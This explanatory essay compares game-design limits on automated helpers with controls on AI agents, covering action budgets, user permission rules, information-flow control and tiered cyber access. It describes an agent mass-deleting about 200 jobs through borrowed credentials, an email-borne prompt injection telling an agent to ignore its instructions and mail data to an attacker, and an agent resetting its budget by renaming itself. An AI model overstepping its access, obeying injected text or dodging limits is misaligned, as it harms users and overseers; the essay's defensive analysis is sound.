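AlphaStar could average no more actions per minute than a typical professional and still make 50 actions in the five seconds that decided a battle, double the professional rate. Action counts also don't measure how accurate the actions are or how many of them matter in combat, as AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out.

DeepMind (2019) says it tightened the limits later that year with help from the professional player Dario Wünsch. Packt Hub gives the new limit as 22 non-duplicated actions every five seconds, or 264 a minute. If the two versions counted actions in roughly the same way, the maximum fell by 12% over a minute and by 56% over five seconds.

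### Budgets that refill

Agents can do a lot of damage quickly too. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes an accident at Anthropic, where Malhotra works on systems that test and merge code. An agent was deleting computing jobs that it believed nobody needed. One step in its command returned nothing, which removed the filter, so the command matched every job. The agent deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. It had permission because it was using Malhotra's credentials.

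Removing the permission to delete would have prevented the accident, but the agent will eventually find something that should be deleted, and a person will have to run the command for it. Malhotra instead recommends a budget on every write (any action that changes something). The budget is an allowance that runs down as the agent acts and refills over time.

Suppose an agent can save up at most 20 deletions and regains 10 an hour. Starting from a full allowance, it can make at most 20 + 10*t* deletions in *t* hours:

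| Time before anyone stops the agent | Most it can delete |
|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 20 |
| 1 hour | 30 |
| 8 hours | 100 |
| 18 hours | 200 |

This agent, left alone, could do as much damage in 18 hours as the real one did in 90 seconds. A budget mostly gives people time to notice a problem, so it needs an alarm as well. Malhotra's team uses an alarm for an agent that investigates failed tests. One morning it alerted an engineer because the agent had opened far more investigations than usual. Each looked reasonable, but dozens had the same underlying cause.

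CCP's method of starting at zero and raising the limit until ordinary work fits seems a good way to choose a budget. If the largest legitimate cleanup in a month deletes 18 jobs, a budget of 20 would allow it and would have stopped the accident after a tenth of the damage. The method works best when legitimate uses are much smaller than harmful ones. In *EVE*, 50 drones were enough for every use CCP wanted to keep, while a large fleet had over a thousand. If some legitimate cleanups delete 150 jobs, no budget will reliably separate them from an accident that deletes 200.

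A limit on the number of actions also has to account for how much each action does, as CCP's change to supercarriers shows. An agent limited to ten emails an hour can address each one to 500 people, and an agent limited to three purchases a day can buy three cars. It is better to count recipients and dollars than messages and purchases. Limiting those amounts is probably the closest that agents come to a limit on effectiveness, because nobody benefits from an agent that writes worse emails, whereas Capcom has a reason to make a one-button move 20% weaker.

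### Limits by consequence

An agent limited to one email can still send a bank statement to a stranger. For actions like this, permission should depend on the consequences of a mistake. Malhotra's team lets an agent turn a skipped software test back on, because a mistake causes a failed build that a person can easily fix. The agent may not skip a test, because a wrongly skipped test lets a bug through unnoticed. The two actions look almost identical in the software, and a limit based only on the number of actions would not distinguish them.

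Malhotra also asks whether the agent can undo an action by itself and how bad the damage could be. If it can't undo the action, or the damage would be unacceptable, a second person has to approve. For example, an agent may switch on a new feature for internal users, but only a person can release it to the public. Malhotra describes his own team's practice and doesn't compare it with that of a team that works differently. He estimates that a written instruction to an agent works about 80% of the time, so he puts the hard limits in separate software that the agent can't alter.

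Ordinary users could set limits by consequence too, by writing a rule such as "never delete anything". Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026. Yan recruited US adults who didn't work in the software industry and had them supervise a simulated agent through one day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach:

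- calling the airport to confirm a flight
- adding $12 of travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old timesheet
- posting publicly that the user was traveling
- reading bank transactions
- reading private messages

The analysis covers 113 people in three groups. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions in advance, letting eight through and referring the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. People in the third group first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

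| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those helped by a model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for making several comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions through. The differences in total time for the group that wrote rules were too uncertain to show that writing rules saved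 time.

Of the group's 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The seven overreach actions came up 245 times. The "never" rules blocked them 31 times and the "allow" rules let them through 15 times. People decided the other 199 cases on the spot and approved 133. The clearest case is private information, where a "never" rule would have blocked both overreach actions and nothing useful, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

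Yan's data don't show why these people approved so many requests. They were asked only about the categories they had set to "ask", so the approval rates aren't strictly comparable. But this can't account for the whole gap. Even if they had refused all 46 actions that their rules handled automatically, their approval rate would have been 133 out of 245, or 54%, still higher than in either of the other groups.

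It is also debatable whether an action is still overreach once the user has approved it. Everyone in the third group who was asked about the call to the airport approved it, and they may have thought it was a good idea. But without the call, the approval rates are still 32%, 40% and 61%. Some approvals also went against what participants had said before the simulated day began, when they were asked how they would want the agent to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, someone in the third group had answered "never" but later received a request for that action under an "ask" rule. They approved 24 of these requests.

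The day was a simulation, so no real money or messages were at stake. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar among those assigned at random. The study shows that people can write rules for an agent and still leave nearly all the decisions for later. Because it compares three complete designs, it doesn't prove that writing rules makes people careless. Participants felt equally in control in all three groups.

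The cap in *EVE*, by contrast, was settled in advance, and nobody could approve a 51st drone in the middle of a battle. Yan suggests narrower rules that people might be more willing to commit to, such as allowing messages to one person after the user has repeatedly approved them. A spending limit would be another such rule. With a limit of $20 a day, the agent could have bought the insurance without asking, but not the lounge pass. Buying the insurance would still be overreach, but the agent could never spend more than $20 a day without approval.

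Software also has to recognize which rule applies. Yan built a program, not used in the experiment, that sorts an agent's possible actions by their consequences. In a simulation of "never" rules, it let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to act as a security barrier on its own.

### When the controllers are also software

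*EVE*'s cap made large-scale delegation difficult because every extra controller had to be a person who was paying attention. A fleet with 25 controllers needed 25 people and had to coordinate them in a battle. Agents can supervise other agents, so a user who reaches a limit of 50 agents per supervisor can start another supervisor. One person with 25 supervisors can run 1,250 agents, which equals the number of drones in the example fleet. If supervisors can also have supervisors, a limit of 50 at each level allows 2,500 agents with two levels and 125,000 with three.

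A cap per controller is therefore close to useless for agents unless every supervisor's agents count toward the total of one person who is accountable for what they do. Malhotra describes the same loophole in budgets. If an agent can choose the name it acts under, it can use up the allowance for "Sachin", call itself "Sachin two" and start again with a full one. At Anthropic, separate software labels each action with an identity that the agent can't change, and any jobs the agent starts inherit the label, so budgets tied to the label don't grow when an agent creates helpers. The label has to be traceable to a person, because if it identified only the session, a user could get a new budget by opening a new session.

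Counting by person also has weaknesses. CCP's cap applies to a character, so a player with several accounts could presumably get several caps, and a user with several accounts could do the same with agents. A person responsible for 50 agents may also pay little attention and approve every request, much as Yan's participants approved most of the overreach they had asked to see.

The limit can also apply to whatever the agents are acting on. After the accident at Anthropic, a neighboring team capped the total number of items of each kind that can be deleted per hour in a namespace, which is a separate area of the computing system. The cap is the same for one agent or a thousand, whoever started them. People can override it in an emergency, but the override does not work inside an agent's session. However, a single faulty agent can use up the hour's allowance and leave none for the engineers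 who share the namespace.

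## Limits on what automated helpers may know

Caps, delays and budgets limit what a helper does, but a designer can also limit the information it works from. Suppose poison hits one player in a group of 20, and the healer runs a program that helps with cures. If the designer limits the program's actions, it may point out the victim, but the healer has to cast the spell. If the designer limits its information instead, the program may cast the spell, but the healer has to find out who needs it.

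Blizzard has put both kinds of limit on addons, the programs that players write to extend the interface of *World of Warcraft*.

### Automatic targeting and radar

With an early addon called Decursive, the healer only had to press one button, and the addon chose a player and removed the harmful effect. Blizzard stopped this about 20 years ago, in patch 2.0, according to PC Gamer's *As World of Warcraft winds down its combat AddOn support*.

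A decade later, the worry was "radar" addons, which read players' positions during raids (boss fights for large groups). According to MMO-Champion's *Gamescom Developer Interview*, Blizzard accepted addons that showed timers for a boss's attacks but disliked ones that told players exactly where to move. In patch 7.1, Blizzard stopped addons from reading players' positions in dungeons, raids and player-versus-player matches (notice on MMO-Champion, 2016).

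At least one author had a way around this. CurseForge's *ToraRange* describes a radar that used other functions to gather the distances between players, shared them between copies of the addon, and calculated rough positions. This is possible because the distances between three players fix the shape of the triangle they form. The author warned that it would work badly in small groups. Still, hiding a fact achieves little if a program can work it out from facts that remain visible.

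Blizzard later began hiding particular effects too. An aura is a temporary effect on a character in the game, and a private aura is one that most addons get very little information about, as PC Gamer explains.

### A one-button helper without the delay

Within hours of the Single-Button Assistant's release in June 2025, players were circulating a stronger version without the built-in delay. Mein-MMO reported that this version took its recommendations from an addon called Hekili instead of the assistant. A script for WeakAuras, a popular toolkit for custom displays and calculations, then wrote each recommended ability into a macro (a button that runs a player's own commands) during the fight, so the player only had to keep pressing the button. In a forum thread, *My Friends after 18 hours*, one player said the script did more damage to a practice target than they could.

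Blizzard stepped in within hours of the script becoming known, according to Mein-MMO. Addons no longer seemed able to write macros during a fight, and Mein-MMO thought only a bug had let them do so before. The fix limited what addons could do without limiting what they could know, so Hekili could presumably still work out the best ability and show it to a player, who could then press the right button.

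### Values an addon can show but not read

The expansion *Midnight*, released in March 2026, limited the information available to addons. Ion Hazzikostas, the game's director, gives the reasons in Blizzard's *Combat Philosophy and Addon Disarmament in Midnight*. Addons had moved from displaying information to processing it and recommending decisions. Much of the skill in the game is making quick decisions, and a program with complete information makes them faster and more reliably than any person. Groups began to require particular addons. When addons made fights too easy, players complained of dullness, so designers added complexity or cut the time to react. This left players without addons at a clear disadvantage.

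Blizzard's solution was the "secret value". An addon can receive one and pass it on, but can't use what is inside. Suppose a character has an attack that works best when a boss is below 35% health. An addon could previously read the boss's health, compare it with 35, and flash a warning at the right moment. Warcraft Wiki's *Patch 12.0.0/API changes* lists what an addon may now do with a secret number such as this one:

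| What the addon tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Store the number or pass it to another of its functions | Allowed |
| Draw a health bar | Allowed, and the game fills in the length |
| Color the bar from green to red as health falls | Allowed, and the game picks the color |
| Check whether the number is below 35 | Error |
| Subtract it from an earlier reading | Error |
| Measure the bar after drawing it | Error |

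The last row closes a loophole, since an addon could otherwise work out the boss's health from the length of the bar. For the same reason, if an object on the screen has a secret position, anything attached to it does too, according to a technical note that Blizzard (2025) sent to addon authors. Inside dungeons and raids, chat messages also become secret, and addons can't send messages to other players, the method ToraRange used to share its distances.

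Blizzard's own interface code can still read everything, so the Single-Button Assistant continues to recommend attacks. But every player has it, and Blizzard decides how good it is.

### Starting strict

Blizzard began public testing with the strictest version of the rules and then loosened it, much as CCP had started from a complete ban on drone assist. Hazzikostas wanted to avoid a cycle of authors finding loopholes and Blizzard closing them.

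The strict version broke many harmless addons. PC Gamer's *World of Warcraft's add-on changes aren't over* mentions ElvUI and Bartender, which customize the interface, along with accessibility tools and addons for playing with a controller. Hazzikostas said the extent of the damage surprised him. Addons that look identical to a player may work differently. One might recolor Blizzard's health bars, while another builds new bars from raw combat data. The second kind had trouble with secret values.

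Blizzard then let addons read some information again, such as the Runes that a Death Knight spends on attacks. It also applied the strictest limits only in dungeons, raids and player-versus-player matches. Elsewhere, an unfair advantage matters less, and some role-playing addons need to send messages in the background. Hazzikostas denied that this was a retreat and said the plan had always been to swing the pendulum all the way over and then "creep it back in a measured way".

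Starting with strict limits drove away some addon developers, and loosening the limits may not bring them back. By November 2025 the developers of WeakAuras and ElvUI had announced that they would retire their addons from the current game, and Blizzard Watch (2025) warned that it would be hard to get such people back. The limits also didn't loosen steadily. In April 2026, Veyska (2026) reported in *12.0.5 in-combat error #4* that an addon that only displayed the player's speed had stopped working in combat. The speed was now secret, so the addon could no longer compare it with another number, as it needed to.

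Blizzard built replacements for much of what it took away, including a damage meter, a tracker for abilities that need time to recharge, spoken alerts, and a timeline of upcoming boss attacks. Blizzard's *How Midnight's Upcoming Game Changes Will Impact Combat Addons* says addons can redraw this timeline, for example as a stack of countdown bars. The designers also planned to give players an extra second or two to react in some fights. Hazzikostas hoped the replacements would also reduce cheating, because players in games that ban addons still want damage meters and break the rules to get them.

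### What the leading guilds did

In spring 2026 the best guilds (organized groups of players) raced to finish the new raids first. One boss, Lightblinded Vanguard, hit several players at once with an effect that killed them unless a teammate removed it within seconds. Guilds were beating the bosses faster than Blizzard wanted, so Blizzard raised the number of targets from four to eight. The guilds wrote an addon that assigned the rescues, used it openly on their video streams, and won. The gaming site Inven Global concluded that the restrictions had failed. The most influential players still had powerful addons, ordinary players had lost theirs, and Blizzard had done nothing about it.

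Wowhead's *Lightblinded Vanguard Dispel "Weakaura" No Longer Works Due to Hotfix* (2026) reported in May that Blizzard had made the effects secret again and the addon no longer worked. Blizzard had created the loophole itself more than two months earlier by making the effects readable so that healers could see who needed help. The fix came too late to affect the race, and by then Blizzard had also cut the number of targets back to four.

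The final boss, L'ura, was a harder case. At the highest difficulty, each player briefly saw only part of a sequence of symbols, and the group had to work out the full order within seconds. Guilds built an addon that let players type in the symbols they had seen and then showed everyone the sequence. Limiting what an addon can know can't easily stop this, because the players read the symbols themselves. In one public version, CurseForge's *BunnyWithLura*, one player presses a button for each symbol, and the addon displays the resulting chat messages without being able to read them.

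Cortyn, a writer at Mein-MMO, thought players could just barely solve the symbols by communicating very quickly. But the fight also required a long series of precisely timed interruptions, which Cortyn considered impossible to perform reliably without an addon. Blizzard kept releasing hotfixes that disabled parts of the guilds' addons. It also made the enemies that players had to interrupt easier to select, which suggests that it accepted some of the criticism.

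Blizzard's designers defend the policy as a whole. In Icy Veins' *Blizzard Interview*, Taylor Sanders, a lead encounter designer, says a major goal was to keep new and returning players from feeling they had to download a huge package of addons. Sanders concedes that some of the best players still felt obliged to use addons that perform calculations. Patch 12.1 therefore stopped addons from reading auras directly. Addons can instead have the game display a filtered set of auras, according to a Blizzard statement on Wowhead. Sanders's team has also returned to designing fights in which each player sees different information, a type of fight that addons had made pointless.

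Hazzikostas had predicted loopholes before the launch. He said Blizzard would act quickly if a workaround felt both required and frustrating, and would otherwise usually wait for the next set of raids. By August 2026 he thought the game was much closer to the goal of addons giving no competitive advantage, according to Wowhead's *Tettles Interview with Ion Hazzikostas and Paul Kubit* (2026). He also admitted that Blizzard could have explained the changes better.

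The critics and the designers are mostly talking about different players. The critics' evidence comes from a few guilds at the highest difficulty, where the policy clearly failed at first. The designers' main claim is about ordinary players, and they haven't published figures to support it. The claim is plausible, though, and one PC Gamer writer who had called the plan "misguided" came to prefer the new rules.

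### Why read access is risky for agents

For an agent, the corresponding distinction is between read access, which lets it see data, and write access, which lets it change or send something. Combining the two is risky, as with the agent that could email a bank statement to a stranger. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an attacker can cause such a leak by getting the agent to include private data in an ordinary-looking message.

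Attackers can plant instructions in the data an agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains instructions to ignore the previous ones and send the top email in the mailbox to an attacker. Removing the agent's read or write access would make it useless for the user's task.

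Information-flow control leaves both permissions in place and restricts what may pass between them. Software attaches two labels to every piece of data. The confidentiality label lists who may read it, and the integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. When an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter labels. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a budget, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a salary list, then a summary of both may go only to

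{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies the same principle to paraphrases and coded references, so rewording a record doesn't remove its label. Integrity works similarly, since one untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted.

The software checks these labels before the agent acts. It allows data to leave only if every recipient is on the list of readers, and it allows a consequential action only if the agent decided on it using trusted data alone. A designer can require both checks or only one.

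### Agents that pass along sealed values

In the email example, the second check stops the agent from sending the summary, because once the agent has read the emails, every later decision rests partly on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft avoid this with a system called FIDES, which uses something very like secret values. FIDES stores the emails in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can have a second model, which has no tools, summarize the contents into another variable, and can then have the email tool send that variable's contents to the manager.

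The attacker's text reaches only the second model. It might spoil the summary, but it can't change the recipient, because the planner took the manager's address from the user's request. A policy that checks where the address came from, and whether the manager may read the emails, would let the message through.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack and completed more tasks than a basic agent, which was often blocked after reading untrusted data. The gain was 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with o1. With the policies switched off, FIDES reduced task completion by 6.3%. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle variables better.

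### Tasks that depend on the data

Sealed values work well for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, which a single sequence of steps can solve whatever the data contains. For example, an agent can forward the latest email from Ana to Ben using the same steps whatever the email says.

Many useful tasks fail this test. Costa and colleagues give the example of a request to "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app". What the agent has to do depends on what the list says, such as paying the gas bill or booking a dentist, so an agent that can't read the list can't complete the request.

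The comparison with *World of Warcraft* is also weakest here. Blizzard wanted to take decisions away from addons and give them back to players. Somebody who delegates a to-do list wants the agent to make the decisions, so having to make them personally is a drawback of keeping the agent secure.

Designers have found partial solutions. In FIDES, the second model can answer a question about the hidden data in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no. An attacker might make the answer false but can't fit a new instruction into it. For the to-do list, the format might be a choice between "pay a bill", "book an appointment" and "other", although somebody would have to choose the options in advance. The planner can also open the variable and read everything, but the policies then restrict what it may do. CaMeL, an earlier design from 2025, is stricter. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security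 and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL's plan can't depend on anything the tools return. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a separate agent reads the untrusted data and can keep using tools, but under tighter restrictions.

Labels also tend to accumulate. An agent that reads a confidential report and then a public web page holds both secret and untrusted data, and anything it produces afterward may inherit both labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. The addon that could no longer display a player's speed had a similar problem, because a rule meant for dangerous information also covered something harmless. The same paper points out that agents may have good reasons to follow outside instructions, such as those in a software manual, or to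 release selected private information. It suggests that a verified signature on a manual could justify looser rules.

A person can also approve the exceptions. Like the players who typed in L'ura's symbols, this person is allowed to read the information and decides to pass it on. But people approve too readily, as they did in Yan's experiment. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of permission requests.

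Flowsh is a version of the shell, the program through which an agent runs typed commands, designed to ask for approval less often. One command can start other programs and access many files, so nobody can reliably predict its effects. Flowsh therefore tracks which files and websites a command reads, and ignores the labels of files that were available but unread. It keeps file changes in a temporary layer until the command has finished, then applies them if the policy or the user allows it. It can't undo a network transmission, so it blocks suspicious ones before they leave, and the agent has to ask for approval to try again.

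Kim and colleagues compared it with a permissive setup that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe:

| | Approval requests per completed task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Office-style tasks | 5.8 times fewer | 7.9 percentage points lower |
| Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks | 22.5 times fewer | 9.7 percentage points lower |

That is probably a good trade for most users if getting fewer requests leads them to read the remaining ones, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this. The first row is a rough estimate because there were only 17 office-style tasks, and 7.9 points is little more than one task. In a separate test with 19 attack cases and nobody to approve anything, no attack succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled what the model wrote after the injection.

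## Tiers of strength and tiers of access

The limits described so far make an automated helper weaker, slower or less informed. Some game organizers instead keep an option at full strength and restrict where players may use it, usually because they can't change it. Smogon, a fan organization for competitive Pokémon, doesn't make the games, so it can't reduce a creature's strength. Wizards of the Coast makes the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, but it can't change the text printed on cards people already own. AI companies have a related problem, because the skill that lets a model find security flaws for defenders also lets it find them for attackers.

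### Pokémon sorted by use

In a Pokémon battle, each player brings up to six creatures, and there are more than 1,000 to choose from. If everything were legal in every match, most players would probably pick from the same few dozen. Smogon therefore runs a series of formats called tiers. Smogon's *Tiering FAQ* lists them from strongest to weakest as OverUsed, UnderUsed, RarelyUsed, NeverUsed and PU. Players may use a Pokémon only in its own tier or a higher one.

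A Pokémon's tier depends on its usage, the share of teams that include it. The cutoff has been 4.52% since late 2019. Hogg, in *Tiering for Generation 8*, explains that a Pokémon counts as OverUsed if it has at least a 50% chance of appearing in 15 randomly chosen games. If its usage is *p*, the chance of meeting it at least once in 15 games is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15. Setting that to 50% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/15) = 4.52%.

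Smogon previously used 20 games, which gives a cutoff of 3.41%, so a Pokémon on 4% of teams would have been OverUsed under the old rule but is UnderUsed now. Smogon repeats the calculation on UnderUsed battles to decide which Pokémon drop to RarelyUsed, and does the same for the lower tiers.

In the regular cycle, Smogon recalculates every three months from a plain average of the monthly figures. A Pokémon that hardly anyone uses can drop sooner. Marty, in *Gen 9 Smogon University Usage Statistics Discussion Thread*, gives the cutoffs, and the last column here follows from the formula above:

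| Data so far | Drops if average usage is below | Games needed for a 50% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.53% | 45 |
| Two months | 2.28% | 30 |
| Three months | 4.52% | 15 |

No Pokémon can rise early. When one rises out of UnderUsed, players there lose it, and whatever it was keeping in check gets stronger. Hogg says a single popular sample team could cause such a rise, only for the Pokémon to fall back a few months later. Drops do less damage because Smogon can ban a newcomer that turns out to be too strong. Averaging also helps against fads, since a Pokémon that is normally on 2% of teams needs a month above 9.5% to rise. One player wanted to return the cutoff to 3.41%, but another replied that this would change how many Pokémon each tier contains without reducing how many move between tiers.

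Smogon also gives a team more weight if its player is likely to be better than a set standard. *Proposal Addressing Smogon's 10+ Year old Usage Stat Problems* objects that enough weak players can still make a poor Pokémon look good. Suppose experts bring 1,000 teams with a weight of 1 each, and beginners bring 20,000 with a weight of 0.05 each, so the two groups count equally. A Pokémon on 0.5% of expert teams and 9% of beginner teams has a weighted usage of 4.75%, which makes it OverUsed even though experts almost never pick it.

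Smogon doesn't use win rates. Marty points out that its matchmaking pairs players of similar skill, so everyone tends toward winning half their matches, and a Pokémon's win rate mostly reflects how popular it is with beginners. Riot Games also matches players by skill, but it relies on win rates for most players. The difference is probably that Pokémon players often keep one team for many matches, so a strong team raises its owner's rating until the opponents are just as strong. A *League of Legends* player who switches to an overpowered champion for one match keeps the same rating and wins more.

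### Bans, Ubers and Anything Goes

Usage alone misses some problems, because a Pokémon may be too weak to be popular in OverUsed and still be too strong for UnderUsed. When Smogon opens a new lower tier, it allows every eligible Pokémon for a month to see what happens. A council then votes on quick bans until the tier settles. After that, most bans go through a public test, in which players who earn a high enough rating can vote. Pokémon that are banned from UnderUsed but aren't popular enough for OverUsed go on a separate list.

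Pokémon that are too strong for OverUsed go to a tier called Ubers. According to an older Smogon guide, every Pokémon was legal in Ubers. In 2014, the games' developers introduced Mega Rayquaza, which was so strong that Smogon banned it even there. Smogon created Anything Goes, a format with no bans or extra rules, so that players could still use it somewhere. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* cites this tier as an unintended effect of a developer's change.

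Smogon's tiers limit which Pokémon can be used in each format, but any player can enter any tier. Even a beginner can use Mega Rayquaza in Anything Goes, because the opponent has agreed to face it.

### One copy per deck

*Magic* players build decks of at least 60 cards and can usually include up to four copies of any card. Wizards of the Coast keeps a separate banned list for each format. On November 10, 2025, it banned Vivi Ornitier from Standard, the format for recent cards, but left it legal in Modern, where players have many more cards to choose from.

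Vintage, the format with the widest choice of cards, also has a restricted list. Players may put only one copy of a restricted card in a deck, instead of the usual four. With four copies in a 60-card deck, a player has about a 40% chance of holding at least one in an opening hand of seven cards. With one copy, the chance is about 12%. The card is just as strong but turns up much less often, so players can still use famous old cards without building every deck around them. However, a player who draws the single copy may win by luck.

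### One model under two names

AI companies sort users into access tiers and models into capability tiers, which group models by what they can do and attach rules to each group. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model for two access tiers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two versions have the same underlying model and the same price. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while Mythos is for people whose work in those fields Anthropic has approved.

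Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says the model is good enough at cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that people could misuse it for large cyberattacks or dangerous bioweapons. Software therefore checks requests to Fable. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5.

Passing flagged requests to a weaker model makes sense because most of them are probably harmless. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and the software flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 95 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Refusing them all would leave about 10,000 harmless requests unanswered, while a weaker model can still help with most of them.

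The safeguards seem to cost little in other work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos scored 75.3%. Security researchers are the ones who notice the difference, and they can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three access tiers since October 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
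|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

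All three tiers include Mythos but differ in which safeguards Anthropic relaxes. Anthropic assesses applicants mainly on their identity, the kind of work they do and their account security. Someone applying alone for Defense Access needs a government photo ID. A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) needs proof of the company's security program and evidence of the team's experience, such as certifications or a redacted test report. The company also has to confirm that it does background checks. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government.

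These checks make it harder for a criminal to apply under a false name or take over an approved account, but a dishonest employee could still pass them. The limits on users reduce that risk somewhat, much as the restricted list reduces how often a card appears. If an organization using Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the extra access until the organization is back within the limit. Anthropic has no counterpart to Anything Goes, since even at the highest tier it prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

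### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI started its own program in February 2026, with OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). When it added tiers that April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted its aim of reaching many defenders with Anthropic's decision to give an earlier Mythos model to only about 40 organizations. The two approaches have since become more alike. OpenAI now calls its program Daybreak, and OpenAI offers two access tiers, Blue and Red:

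| Models | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

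Blue is for everyday defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking patches, and individual adults can apply for it. Red is for advanced security testing and is generally open only to approved businesses. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could help cybersecurity in general. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval.

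After approval, an administrator still has to enable access for particular people or projects, and people who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through ChatGPT then have to turn it on themselves. This applies the principle of least privilege to people, so accountants at an approved company don't get an exploit-writing assistant by default.

The table shows a side effect of sorting both models and users into tiers. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but generally not on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol unless the user's organization also has Red approval. A defender with only Blue approval may therefore have to choose between the newer model and the more permissive one. Smogon's players don't have this problem because a Pokémon's tier is the same for everybody.

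GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, 2026, has the tightest rules. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model's cybersecurity capabilities Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. In OpenAI's tests, it reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Access requires separate approval, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that software must by default connect to GPT-6 Cyber from a network address on an approved list.

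### A threshold for biology

Anthropic also tests its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers known weapons, and Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached it in the model's September 2026 system card. The higher one, CB-2, covers novel weapons. In a review of the public evidence, MCNAIR describes CB-2 as the point where a model could replace the extremely specialized expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy such a weapon.

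Anthropic used both human-run and automated tests to judge that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, and it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. MCNAIR notes that the case for Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on tests that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test it identifies, on designing RNA sequences, dates from May 2026. Tests that need many experts are hard to repeat properly for every model when a new one comes out every couple of months.

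A threshold like this classifies the model, not the user, so no user qualifies for anything by it. It informs the decision about which safeguards the model needs, such as the biology filter on Fable. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. That is probably more realistic, since danger doesn't jump at a particular test score, but it makes the company's decisions harder for outsiders to check. In Pokémon, by contrast, anyone can check a tier placement by looking up whether the Pokémon's usage is above 4.52%.

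### Sorting before and after release

Smogon decides which tier a Pokémon belongs in by letting people use it and measuring how often they do. When new Pokémon arrived in June 2020, Smogon sorted them using about 13 days of battles, according to a later post in Hogg's thread. A Pokémon on less than 4.52% of OverUsed teams dropped to UnderUsed, and one on less than about 0.08% dropped all the way to PU. The method worked well enough that Smogon planned to use it again that autumn. If Smogon put a Pokémon in the wrong tier, some matches were less fun until the next update.

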